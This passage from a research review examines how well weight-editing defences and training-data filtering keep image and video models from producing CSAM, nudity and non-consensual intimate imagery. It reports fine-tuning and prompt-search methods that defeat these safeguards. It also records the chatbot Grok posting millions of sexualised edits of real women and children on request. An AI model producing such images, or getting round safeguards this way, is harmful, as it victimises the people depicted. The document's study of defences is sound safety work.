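where L is the fine-tuning error. The second term penalises distance from the released weights θ, and a larger ρ allows the weights to move further. The program can then calculate how a change in θ would alter the end point without retracing every step. ResAlign also trains across several fine-tuning configurations, so that its resistance does not depend on one choice of settings.

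The tests of ResAlign in *Erased but Recoverable* were run by researchers outside the ResAlign team, though they have a competing method. For nudity, DreamBooth training on dogs changed little. Ordinary prompts succeeded 12% of the time before training and 14% afterwards, and the first search stayed at 38%. For guns, the first search's success rate was 36% before training, 56% after training on dogs and 22% after training on a person. The tests used only harmless pictures for fine-tuning, so they do not show how ResAlign would respond to someone trying to restore nudity.

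### The 2,500-step result

*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) has the largest step count for an image model. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the method resists up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content while still letting the model learn from harmless pictures.

GIFT alternates between two kinds of update. One trains the whole denoising network on harmless pictures in the usual way, to preserve its normal abilities. The other changes only the cross-attention weights and minimises

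−|ε̂ − ε|² + β × Σ |zⱼ − nⱼ|²

The first term increases the error between the predicted noise ε̂ and the true noise ε on harmful pictures. The second pushes zⱼ, the intermediate result of layer j for such a picture, towards nⱼ, random noise with the same mean and variance. The constant β balances the two terms. Abdalla and colleagues include the second term because a network can give useless final predictions while its inner layers still hold information about the concept. Fine-tuning would then only have to reconnect that information to the output. Turning the intermediate results into noise is meant to remove it.

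GIFT was compared with ESD and with IMMA, an earlier defence that simulates harmful fine-tuning. For Van Gogh's style, the protected models were trained on 20 pictures. The ESD model recovered the style within 100 steps, while GIFT blocked it completely until about step 600. After that, the GIFT model began to produce pictures that resembled the training examples, but it still could not apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat.

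The 2,500-step figure comes from the test on pornographic pictures. Abdalla and colleagues show sample outputs after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, and GIFT's pictures remain noisy or unrecognisable throughout. They looked no further than 2,500 steps, so they may have stopped before the defence failed. But a few sample pictures cannot establish a low success rate. A model that produced a prohibited picture once in 20 attempts could easily show none in a small sample, and an adversary would need only 59 attempts for a 95% chance of getting one. The Van Gogh result also shows that the number of steps the defence withstands depends on the concept.

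Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that GIFT does not guarantee full immunity and that more sophisticated methods might get around it. It protects against one concept at a time and needs a representative set of harmful images, which may be hard to assemble. For CSAM, very few developers could lawfully use such a set.

### What outsiders have found

The limit of several hundred steps that Casper and colleagues report from outside tests comes mostly from language models. It doesn't directly contradict GIFT's result, but it is a reason for caution because many defences for image and language models use the same ideas. GIFT, for example, takes its noising term from a method for language models, and Casper and colleagues list it among several kinds of technique that nobody has yet compared thoroughly. Ordinary safety training and unlearning methods often fail sooner, within dozens of steps.

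Casper and colleagues also point out that each defence trains against a narrow class of attacks. Most tests use fine-tuning, but people can alter a model in other ways, such as merging it with another model, removing some of its weights or storing them at lower precision. Researchers have shown that such changes can weaken safeguards, but have not used them to attack tamper-resistant models. Casper and colleagues suggest that training against more varied attacks might help, and that training applied after a model has learned something may never remove it deeply.

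Abdalla and colleagues' tests of IMMA are one piece of outside evidence on image models. In the Van Gogh test, IMMA's model produced only noise at every point shown, up to step 1,300, which is beyond the several hundred steps in the review. However, the model also became much worse at learning harmless subjects. Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern in language models, which tend to lose much of their general ability when given defences that survive repeated fine-tuning. When Abdalla and colleagues combined IMMA with ESD, the resulting model neither blocked sexual content nor learned harmless subjects well, so adding one weight-based defence to another does not always make a model safer.

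*Erased but Recoverable* states that SHACE, like other methods that erase concepts by changing weights, offers no general guarantee against explicit relearning. Training on pictures of the erased concept rebuilds the model's ability to draw it. How much of that ability returns may depend on the pictures, the training method and the length of training. SHACE's low success rates therefore apply to people who customise a model for other purposes.

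### The cost of relearning

At the speed that Creţu and colleagues measured, 300 fine-tuning steps take about a minute and 2,500 take about eight minutes. Current models are much larger than the one they used, but even if each step took a hundred times as long, 2,500 steps would take about 13 hours. A safeguard would have to withstand more than three billion steps at the measured speed to last 20 years, their example target.

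Since the computing is this quick and cheap, any real obstacle would have to be a lack of training pictures or technical skill. Casper and colleagues leave open whether data is an obstacle, but the experiments suggest that pictures are easy to obtain for adult nudity and artistic styles. Abdalla and colleagues restored Van Gogh's style to an edited model with 20 pictures, and Gao and colleagues used synthetic pictures for their harmful training sets. The law is a more serious barrier for CSAM, but it will not deter people who already have such material, and they are among the people it is most important for the safeguard to stop.

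The skill required is also a weak barrier. Kamachee and colleagues cite a large model-sharing platform's own count of 446,000 LoRA add-ons trained there in 2024. But most people who train an add-on are customising a model that already has the general ability they need, which is easier than defeating a tamper-resistant safeguard. An attack on such a safeguard may need several tries with different settings, and some people will give up. For this reason, Kamachee and colleagues still regard existing weight edits as a barrier to misuse, though they describe most as brittle.

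However, only one person has to restore a model's ability to draw sexual content. They can then share the modified weights or a small add-on file, which other people can use without fine-tuning the model themselves. Tamper resistance makes the first person's work harder, but the effort for everyone else depends on how easily they can find and download the result.

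## Filtering the training data

Fine-tuning can revive an erased concept because the edited model had already learned to draw it. With data filtering, the developer removes pictures of the concept before training, so there should be nothing to revive. Thorn and All Tech Is Human, two non-profits, recommend keeping pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu and colleagues found no existing evidence that removing pictures of children from the data prevents CSAM, so they tested it themselves.

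### From a concept to a filtered dataset

A developer who filters a training set works through five steps:

1. Choose the set of concepts to remove, C.
2. Define each concept, so that it is clear which pictures count.
3. Run a detector over the training set D, which consists of pictures x with captions t.
4. Delete every pair whose picture shows one of the concepts. This leaves D′ = D − {(x, t) : x shows a concept in C}.
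5. Train the model from scratch on D′.

Creţu and colleagues define an image of a child as any depiction of a person under 18, including paintings, digital art and pictures that show only part of a body. This breadth matters because a definition that covered only photographs would leave sculptures of children in the data, and a model might combine the shape of a sculpture with the skin texture it learned from photographs of adults.

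Detection has to be automatic, because training sets can contain billions of pictures and few developers could pay people to check them all. Mistakes are expensive to correct because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a developer may not discover that a filter was inadequate until the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again.

Developers have filtered image data for years, though usually with less care. LAION-5B is a collection of five billion captioned web images used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. Its creators removed CSAM by matching fingerprints of known images and searching captions for keywords, but an investigator still found links to CSAM there in 2023. Ó Ciardha and colleagues conclude that early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from at least some illegal material. For Stable Diffusion 2, the developers also left out images that an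 automatic check rated as probably sexual, but other researchers showed that the model could still produce explicit pictures.

### Why removing illegal images is not enough

An image model can combine things it has only seen separately, an ability researchers call compositional generalisation. A model that has learned to draw cats and space helmets can probably draw a cat in a space helmet, even if no training picture showed one. Similarly, a model that has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM, even if its training data contained none.

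*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) investigated what helps a model produce combinations of visual skills that were missing from its training data. It arranged all possible combinations of two skills in a grid, trained models on some of the cells and tested them on the others. Covering more cells helped the models more than adding pictures to the cells already covered. A web-scraped dataset covers an enormous number of combinations, so it probably prepares a model well to produce the ones that a filter has removed.

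To prevent a model from combining concepts, the developer therefore has to remove at least one of them from the training data. One drastic option is to remove all images of people. Nichol and colleagues did this in 2021 for a version of GLIDE, an early text-to-image model, and afterwards could not get it to draw people. This prevents users from generating NCII or CSAM by prompting, but few would want a general image model that cannot draw people.

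CSAM combines a person under 18 with sexually explicit conduct, so removing either from the training data also removes CSAM itself. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove images of children, because sexually explicit conduct is harder to define and therefore harder to detect. This does not protect adult victims of NCII, since the model still learns to generate adult sexual content. Removing sexual content would address both harms, but the developer would have to decide how to treat medical pictures, classical art and swimwear.

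### How well detectors find children

Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 ways of finding pictures of children. Some estimated ages from faces or bodies, while others asked a model that handles both pictures and text whether a child was present. Caption-based methods used either a language model or lists of up to 556 words, misspellings and emoji. Word lists produced some odd errors, such as flagging captions with the word "celebration" because it contains "brat".

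The tests used 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a collection of web images with cleaned-up captions, and 2,000 from LAION-Face, a collection of pictures with faces. People had labelled which pictures contained children. For each kind of evidence, the table lists the detector that found the most children.

| Test set | Evidence used | Child images found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
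| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Picture | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

On CC3M, using the caption as well as the image halved the share of children the detector missed, from 12.1% to 6.1%, but tripled the false alarms. Creţu and colleagues accepted the false alarms and used this detector to filter all 2.3 million CC3M images, which removed 27.2% of them. By their estimates of how common children are in CC3M, only about a quarter of the removed images contained a child, and about 9,800 images of children remained.

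Time and cost affected the choice of detector for LAION-Face, which has 34 million images. The best detector relied on commercial services and would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and $23,400. The detector used for CC3M processed the images in nine days on eight A100 GPUs, but it found only 87.3% of the children and left about 519,000 pictures of them.

Commercial training sets are far larger than CC3M. If 7% of the pictures in a two-billion-image collection showed children, as in CC3M, a detector that found 93.9% of them would still miss about 8.5 million. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimated that Stable Diffusion-type models begin to imitate a particular face or artistic style once the training data contains 200 to 600 examples. A detector would have to find 99.6% of the pictures of children in CC3M to leave no more than 600. The threshold for a broad category such as children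 may well differ from that for one face, but current detectors fall far short of 99.6%.

### What filtering did to the models

Creţu and colleagues then trained models with the Stable Diffusion 1 design on each collection, with and without the filter. They kept the starting weights, the order of the data and the random noise as similar as possible, so that any difference would come from the filtering. Human raters judged whether the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses, the stand-in for CSAM.

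Filtering made the stand-in only slightly harder to produce. Using the researchers' 900 prepared prompts, an adversary needed 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success against the filtered CC3M model and nine against the filtered LAION-Face model. An automated search for better prompts reduced these figures to nine and seven. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 23% per attempt and take a minute at five seconds each.

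Koltermann's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), an account of the study from Creţu's research centre, CISPA, reports that filtering adds no more than about ten prompts to the effort required. Creţu told Koltermann that the images become harder to generate, but "not hard enough to stop a determined user".

The filter did change how old the children looked. The table shows the average age that raters estimated for the youngest person in successful pictures.

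| Model and test | Trained on CC3M | Trained on LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, prepared prompts | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Filtered, prepared prompts | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |
| Filtered, automated search | 14.6 years | 13.9 years |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | 11.3 years | 9.9 years |

The filtered models may have drawn older children because they were trained mainly on images of adults and extrapolated from those, or because the detector missed more teenagers than toddlers. A 15-year-old is still legally a child, so a developer could fairly say that filtering makes it harder to depict young children by prompting, but not that it prevents the depiction of children.

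Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining protection. After training on 1,000 pictures of children, the filtered CC3M model needed one more attempt than the unfiltered model, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts. Raters were still slightly less sure that the filtered models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses. On the seven-point confidence scale, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from 2.4 points to 0.9 for CC3M and from 2.1 to 0.4 for LAION-Face.

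The fine-tuning used ordinary pictures. The legal risk of collecting CSAM therefore gives no extra protection to a model whose developer removed only images of children from the training data.

Personalisation worked about equally well with and without the filter. Creţu and colleagues personalised the models on three child actors who had become famous too recently to appear in the training data. Ratings of filtered and unfiltered models did not differ significantly, either on whether the pictures showed a child with glasses or on whether they resembled the right child. For ethical reasons the team did not send these pictures to outside raters, so the result rests on five people rating ten pictures per child for each model. A test this small could have missed a slight difference, but probably not a large one.

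### If the filter were perfect

All of these filtered models had been trained on some images of children, so a better detector might solve the problem. Creţu and colleagues tested this with Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion v1.4 was trained.

The model could not draw Sprigatito when prompted with its name or with any of 20 detailed descriptions, each tried five times. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures from a web search, it drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "little cat", which might have helped, but when the model was fine-tuned with the name's letters scrambled into a meaningless word, it still succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts.

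Perfect filtering may therefore be a strong defence against people who can only write prompts, which makes it potentially valuable for hosted models. With an open-weight model, an attacker only has to collect some pictures and fine-tune the model on them. The model could also combine the newly learned concept with glasses, which it already knew, so the concept is not necessarily limited to the kinds of picture in the fine-tuning set.

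These results may not carry over to CSAM. Sprigatito has one fixed design, while children vary in age, build and appearance. A single member of the research team judged the 100 pictures. The models trained on filtered data were small by commercial standards and used one architecture from 2022. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to have a similar effect on newer architectures, because it changes only the data, and expect larger models to combine concepts more easily, but they tested neither prediction. If CSAM is harder to compose than the proxy, the estimate of 12 attempts is too low.

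### Side effects

Pictures of children also contain parents, toys and parks, so removing these pictures changes what the model learns about other subjects. Only the model trained on LAION-Face became worse at drawing playgrounds. Creţu and colleagues suggest that this is because every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures are mostly children's, so the filter removed most of the playground pictures too. More than half of the pictures in CC3M contain no people, so plenty of pictures of empty playgrounds remained after filtering.

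Prompts for "mother" produced an adult woman at least as reliably as before, but the women looked older, and the babies that had often accompanied them disappeared. On LAION-Face, prompts for "mother" and "woman" also produced more paintings and other stylised pictures instead of photographs. The team noticed more head coverings among the mothers but did not measure this.

Some of the damage came from false alarms. Creţu and colleagues trained another pair of models with filters that wrongly removed fewer pictures but found slightly fewer children. The LAION-Face model no longer made mothers look significantly older or women significantly more stylised. The CC3M model, however, became worse at drawing playgrounds and made mothers more stylised. A more accurate detector would help, but even a perfect one would remove every picture of a mother holding her baby.

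### How the share of unsafe images matters

The Creţu study compared filtered models with unfiltered ones. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of unsafe material in the training data and measured the effect on the output. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX.2.

The researchers began with 7.94 million images, all made by other image models. An automatic classifier, LlavaGuard, labelled 96,000 of these, or 1.2%, as unsafe in one of nine categories, including violence, nudity, hate and self-harm. The researchers removed or duplicated unsafe images to create training sets with different proportions of them, and trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on each set. They then gave every model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to produce unsafe images.

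| Training images | Unsafe images among them | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe pictures, with most of the increase at low levels of contamination. Raising the unsafe share of the training data from zero to 1.2% added four percentage points to the share of unsafe pictures, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. A developer who removes half of the unsafe images from a heavily contaminated set may therefore see little benefit, and removing the last few per cent is worth the most effort.

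The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images in the training set, 20.6% of generated pictures were unsafe when the set held eight million images and 26.2% when it held one million. With the proportion fixed at 1.2%, the eight-million and one-million sets gave similar results. Training longer on the same mixture, which shows the model each unsafe image more often, also made little difference. The 100,000-image set did worse than expected from its proportion of unsafe images, perhaps because it had too little variety to train a good model.

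This finding complicates Creţu and colleagues' argument that filtering should be less effective on larger collections, where the same detector leaves more pictures of children behind. They note that the model trained on the larger of their two collections did produce the target more easily. But that collection also had a higher proportion of children after filtering, with about 2% of the remaining pictures in LAION-Face compared with about 0.6% in CC3M. If the proportion matters rather than the number, a detector that finds 94% of children should work about as well on two billion images as on two million. It still would not work well enough, since even 0.6% left the CC3M model able to draw the target in 12 attempts.

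On harmless prompts, about 1% of pictures were unsafe whatever the training data, so ordinary users would notice no difference. On the 9,000 adversarial prompts, removing all the unsafe images from the training data reduced the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%. By the attempts formula, an adversary who accepts any kind of unsafe picture would need 15 attempts instead of 12.

The effect was larger for sexual material. When Friedrich and colleagues removed the unsafe images from the training data, the share of generated pictures classified as nudity fell from 4.5% to 2.7%, and the share classified as sexual content fell from 3.2% to 2.4%. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent relationship with the training data. One likely reason is that a model has to learn what a naked body looks like to depict one, but can produce a hateful picture by combining ordinary things. Filtering is therefore better suited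 to nudity than to hate, although more than half of the nudity remained after filtering.

### Unsafe pictures from safe data

The most surprising result in the table is the 16.6% rate for a model trained on no images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe. The classifier may have missed some, so Friedrich and colleagues used four classifiers and removed every image that any of them flagged, 14.7% of the total. The rate fell only to 13.6%. Another possibility was that the synthetic training images were unusual, but a model trained on 1.5 million filtered web images did worse, at 23.1%.

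The text encoder contributes to the problem, perhaps because it picked up unsafe associations from its own web-scale training data. Replacing it with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to ignore unsafe meanings, lowered the rate to 9.6%. The first version of the paper attributed the remaining unsafe pictures largely to the encoder. For the revised version, the team removed the direction in the encoder's output that best represented unsafe content, but the rate did not fall (15.6% before, 16.8% after). They now think much of the problem lies in the denoising network's ability to combine safe elements into unsafe pictures, though they have not shown directly how it does this.

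The benefit of filtering was also fragile. Fine-tuning on about 3,100 attractive pictures, none of them unsafe, raised the filtered model's rate of unsafe images by 8.7 percentage points, to 25.3%, which is higher than the unfiltered model's rate before fine-tuning. The other models also got worse, and the filtered model was still the safest. Some of the increase may reflect better image quality, since a classifier is more likely to recognise a weapon or a wound in a realistic picture.

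Friedrich and colleagues gave their prompts to 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year. Newer models follow prompts more closely and produce more realistic pictures, so they may produce more unsafe ones even if their developers filter the training data more carefully. Few developers disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to tell whether filtering has improved.

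All of these rates depend on automatic classifiers and on a broad definition of unsafe content that includes pictures of disasters. The study did not involve CSAM or NCII, and it does not estimate how often a model would produce either. A model three times the size of the original gave almost the same results (16.3% with filtered data and 19.7% without), but it was still much smaller than FLUX.2.

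### Does filtering make a model worse?

Friedrich and colleagues found no loss of quality. The filtered and unfiltered models had almost identical FIDs, 28.1 and 27.9, and followed prompts equally well. But Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, found a clear loss. They treated 131 dog-related categories of the ImageNet dataset as safe and the other 869 as unsafe. A model trained on all the categories had an FID of 7.9, while one trained only on the safe categories had 10.7.

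The two results are compatible, because Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2% of their images and Rajan and colleagues removed most of theirs. A photograph of a gun on sand also contains information about sand, shadows and perspective, and a developer who deletes the photograph loses all of it. The loss from filtering therefore depends on how much data is removed and how much of that data is useful for other things. Adult pornography would be a small part of most general collections, while pictures of people are a large part.

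Rajan and colleagues propose a way to keep the useful information. During training, the attention layers have separate sets of weights for safe and unsafe concepts and a third set that both share. For an unsafe picture, a layer with input h computes

g(h, c) = g_shared(h, c_shared) + g_unsafe(h, c_unsafe)

where the caption c comes in two parts. For the gun, c_unsafe might be "a gun" and c_shared "a dark object resting on sand". The shared weights can learn about sand and shadows, and the unsafe weights learn about the gun. Before release, the developer deletes the unsafe weights. In the dog experiment this gave an FID of 8.4, close to that of the model trained on everything. An image classifier recognised the requested unsafe object in 67% of the full model's pictures and in almost none of the new model's.

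The method could let developers filter adult content with less loss of quality, but it requires them to train on the unwanted material first. That rules it out for CSAM, which they cannot lawfully possess. Someone could also still fine-tune the released part of the model on pictures of the missing concept, the same weakness that the Sprigatito test revealed in perfect filtering.

### Why filtering worked better for language models

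The strongest evidence that the effects of filtering can withstand fine-tuning comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to find documents that might be relevant, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then checked some of them. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

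The filtered models scored close to chance on some tests of knowledge related to biological weapons, while their general abilities were unaffected. After O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, they still scored much lower on such tests than the unfiltered model. Defences added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those defences, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

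One reason an image model could learn Sprigatito from 200 pictures may be that a single character involves much less new information than a branch of biology, which consists of many separate facts that can't be worked out from one another. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, and fails for general tendencies such as toxic language. Casper and colleagues see a similar pattern across studies, with good results for whole fields of science and poor ones for toxicity. They also note that OpenAI's attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective, so the details of the method matter as well.

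A visual concept does not fit neatly into either group. It resembles knowledge in that a model needs examples to learn what something looks like, which would explain why filtering worked on nudity in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment. But the permitted pictures already contain most of what a model needs to draw it. Someone who teaches an image model about children, for example, does not have to teach it about faces, hands, clothes or light, because it has already learned these from pictures of adults.

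In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model on about nine million photographs after removing paintings, drawings and other art as thoroughly as they could. They inspected 10,000 of the remaining pictures and found some form of art in about 0.7%, mostly sculptures and logos, but no paintings. They also trained the autoencoder themselves and used a text encoder that had not been trained on pictures, so art could not enter the model through either component.

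The researchers then trained a LoRA add-on for each of 17 artists, using between nine and 50 paintings. In a survey, 76.2% of participants thought the results matched the artist's style better than pictures from Stable Diffusion v1.4 prompted with the artist's name. The same kind of add-on gave about equally good results on Stable Diffusion, although that model was trained on millions of artworks. For some artists, the training pictures that most influenced the results were ordinary photographs. The model had apparently learned most of what it needed from photographs and the rest from a few paintings.

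Fine-tuning data is also cheaper for image models than for text models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps takes little computing (theirs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors), and that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands. They think obtaining good text is harder. The benchmark and documents they used cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise. Pictures of an artist's work, of adult nudity or of children in everyday situations cost almost nothing to collect.

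Success is also measured differently. The language models were tested on hundreds of questions, so a model that relearned a tenth of the material would still have scored badly. Someone using an image model needs only one convincing picture and can throw away the failures.

The filtered language models could still answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included the relevant passage. Adding a second defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of such text, reduced this ability, but no combination tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. For image models, the equivalent of a supplied passage is a reference picture. Ren and colleagues tested a method that copies a style from a reference without fine-tuning. It scored 0.47 for style on Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 on their art-free model, so the reference did not make up for the missing training.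 Models designed to work from reference pictures, such as FLUX.2, might copy styles better.

In a later post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) worries that his paper *Deep Ignorance* gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering and that companies are treating it as a robust solution. He now considers filtering insufficient on its own for open-weight models, because attackers can still fine-tune a model on the missing material or put it in the prompt. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while, but not as models become more capable. He wants developers of open-weight models to invest in ways to stop a released model from learning a prohibited subject at all, and thinks this will take new science, not just more of the known techniques.

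## What people did with filtered and unfiltered models

The experiments on filtered models showed that a few minutes of fine-tuning can teach a model what it is missing, but they do not show how many people will do this. Records of what people upload, download and post give some idea, although they are much messier than laboratory results.

### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI trained version 1 of Stable Diffusion (August 2022) on loosely curated web images, many of them sexual, then filtered adult content out of the data for version 2 (November 2022). Users complained, and Kamachee and colleagues believe the company went back to training on sexual images for the third generation, SDXL (July 2023), although the SDXL technical report does not specify this.

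They counted each generation's derivatives (fine-tuned versions and add-on files made by other people) on the most popular site for sharing models specialised in sexual content. They also used three search terms to look for sexual images there. The totals in the fourth column are calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Derivatives tagged as sexual | Ratio of sexual to other derivatives | All derivatives (approximate) | Search hits for sexual images |
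|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 | 113,000 | over 179,000 |
| Version 2 | 186 | 0.20 | 1,100 | 128 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 47,000 | over 300,000 |

Version 1 has about 200 times as many sexual derivatives as version 2. Much of this gap exists because people rarely used version 2, which has only about a hundredth as many derivatives of any kind. Sexual derivatives make up 17% of version 2's total, compared with 33% for version 1 and 41% for SDXL. The effect of filtering was modest if it only halved the sexual share, but very large if it also led people to abandon version 2.

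Some people left version 2 because of the filter. Kamachee and colleagues quote a forum user who said that the community had abandoned it because it could not make sexual content. Another user complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists. Version 2 had a new text encoder, so artists' names that worked in prompts for version 1 often had less effect. This gave people who cared only about painting styles a separate reason to stay with the older model.

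Worse image quality could also have driven people away, but a general decline in quality would have reduced sexual and other derivatives alike. It would explain the halved share of sexual derivatives only if it affected pictures of people most. That is possible, because a filter for adult content can also mistakenly remove harmless pictures of people from the training data.

Habit probably also kept people on version 1. It had no head start on the sharing site, which opened the same month Stability AI released version 2, but it already had three months of users and guides. Add-ons made for one version generally do not work with the other, so each new add-on for version 1 gave people another reason to keep using it. But habit cannot be the whole explanation, because many people later adopted SDXL.

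The return of sexual derivatives with SDXL makes the case for filtering stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison would, but not conclusive. SDXL was also a larger and better model. Stability AI did not describe its training data, so the belief that SDXL dropped the filter rests partly on the usage figures that the filter is supposed to explain. Kamachee and colleagues describe a strong association and accept that changes in architecture and community preferences may have contributed.

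The comparison is hard to interpret mainly because version 1 remained available. Anyone who wanted sexual images could fine-tune version 2 or download version 1, which could already make them. The low count for version 2 shows that very few people retrain a filtered model when an unfiltered one is free. It does not show what they would have done without version 1, or that people made fewer sexual images overall.

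### The limits of tags and search hits

Tags show how uploaders described their files and search hits show that some text matched, but neither measures how many images people made. One popular add-on can produce more images than a thousand that nobody downloads. The site also stops counting at 100,000 results per search, so the search totals for version 1 and SDXL are minimums.

Sexual content is also a much broader category than NCII, since it includes drawings and invented adults. Kamachee and colleagues treat a model's use for sexual content in general as a reasonable guide to its use for NCII, because searching for NCII directly would raise ethical and legal problems. This assumption is plausible for photorealistic models but weaker for models that specialise in cartoon characters.

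Tags are least reliable for NCII, because people who break a site's rules have a reason not to advertise it. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, examined 34,439 derivatives tagged "Celebrity" on the same site. Only 77 were also tagged "nude", while 4,998 were tagged "sexy". The site prohibited sexual depictions of real people, but mostly judged uploads by their example pictures. A count of explicit tags would therefore have missed nearly all the derivatives that might be used to make NCII.

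### Video models

A similar pattern appeared a few years later with open-weight video models. Kamachee and colleagues studied ten model families that each had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025. They divided each family's share of the results for sexual content by its share of the results for other content. A ratio above 1 means the family is more prominent in sexual content than in other content.

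| Model family | Reddit search hits | Searches for derivatives | Searches for videos | Filtering of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 | One sentence in the technical report |
| CogVideoX | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 | Mentioned by email, without details |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 | None reported |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 | None reported |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no figure | None reported |

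Alibaba, the Chinese company behind Wan, wrote that it had scored all its training data for sexual content and filtered out inappropriate material. Wan nevertheless accounted for 62% of the sexual results in the searches for derivatives and 94% of those in the searches for videos. It also accounted for 91% of the other videos, so its general popularity explains much of its sexual use.

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that Alibaba's filtering was not a strong safeguard. They could not tell why, because Alibaba published no details and did not answer their questions. The filter may have missed a lot of material, or users may have restored the model's ability to generate such material by fine-tuning it. A better filter would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

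The other rows do not show a consistent benefit from filtering either. CogVideoX, whose developers said they had filtered the data, has low ratios on all three measures, but Mochi 1, whose developers reported no filtering, also has low ratios on the two measures available for it. The measures can also differ widely for the same model. LTX-Video's ratio is 0.04 on Reddit and 2.33 in searches for derivatives, so a ranking based on only one measure would mean little.

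### Models of particular people

Counts of derivatives that depict real people come closer to measuring NCII. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 of these derivatives, 80% of them LoRA add-ons, which were downloaded about 14.9 million times in total between November 2022 and the end of 2024. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found a similar number, 33,804, which was 15% of the derivatives in their dataset. Both studies relied on the site's labels, so their agreement does not confirm that the labels are accurate.

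Nearly all the targets are women. Hawkins and colleagues hand-labelled 2,083 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux and judged that 96% depicted women. Among the 100 most downloaded celebrity derivatives, 97 depicted a woman and one a man. Some targets were not widely known, including a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. None of the pages examined mentioned the subject's consent.

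New uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of new Flux add-ons on the site depicted real people. Stable Diffusion had been available for two years but had not satisfied the demand. Flux, a more capable open-weight model, seems to have increased the supply of these add-ons, though the timing alone does not prove it.

A few people produced a large share of the celebrity derivatives. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded at least one, a single person had uploaded 975, while almost half had uploaded only one. Most people who downloaded the files therefore did not need to train anything.

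These figures measure NCII only indirectly. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and some people may have used the files for harmless portraits. But each file can produce unlimited images, and public sites do not show files that people keep or exchange privately. An add-on for a classmate has fewer potential users than one for a film star and could identify its maker, so victims who are not public figures are probably underrepresented in public counts.

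### Grok

Hosted models can also produce sexual images of real people on a huge scale if the operator allows it. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to edit pictures in public. In late December 2025, people began asking it to undress women and children in photographs. Musk drew attention to the feature on 31 December by posting a picture of himself in a bikini.

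Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

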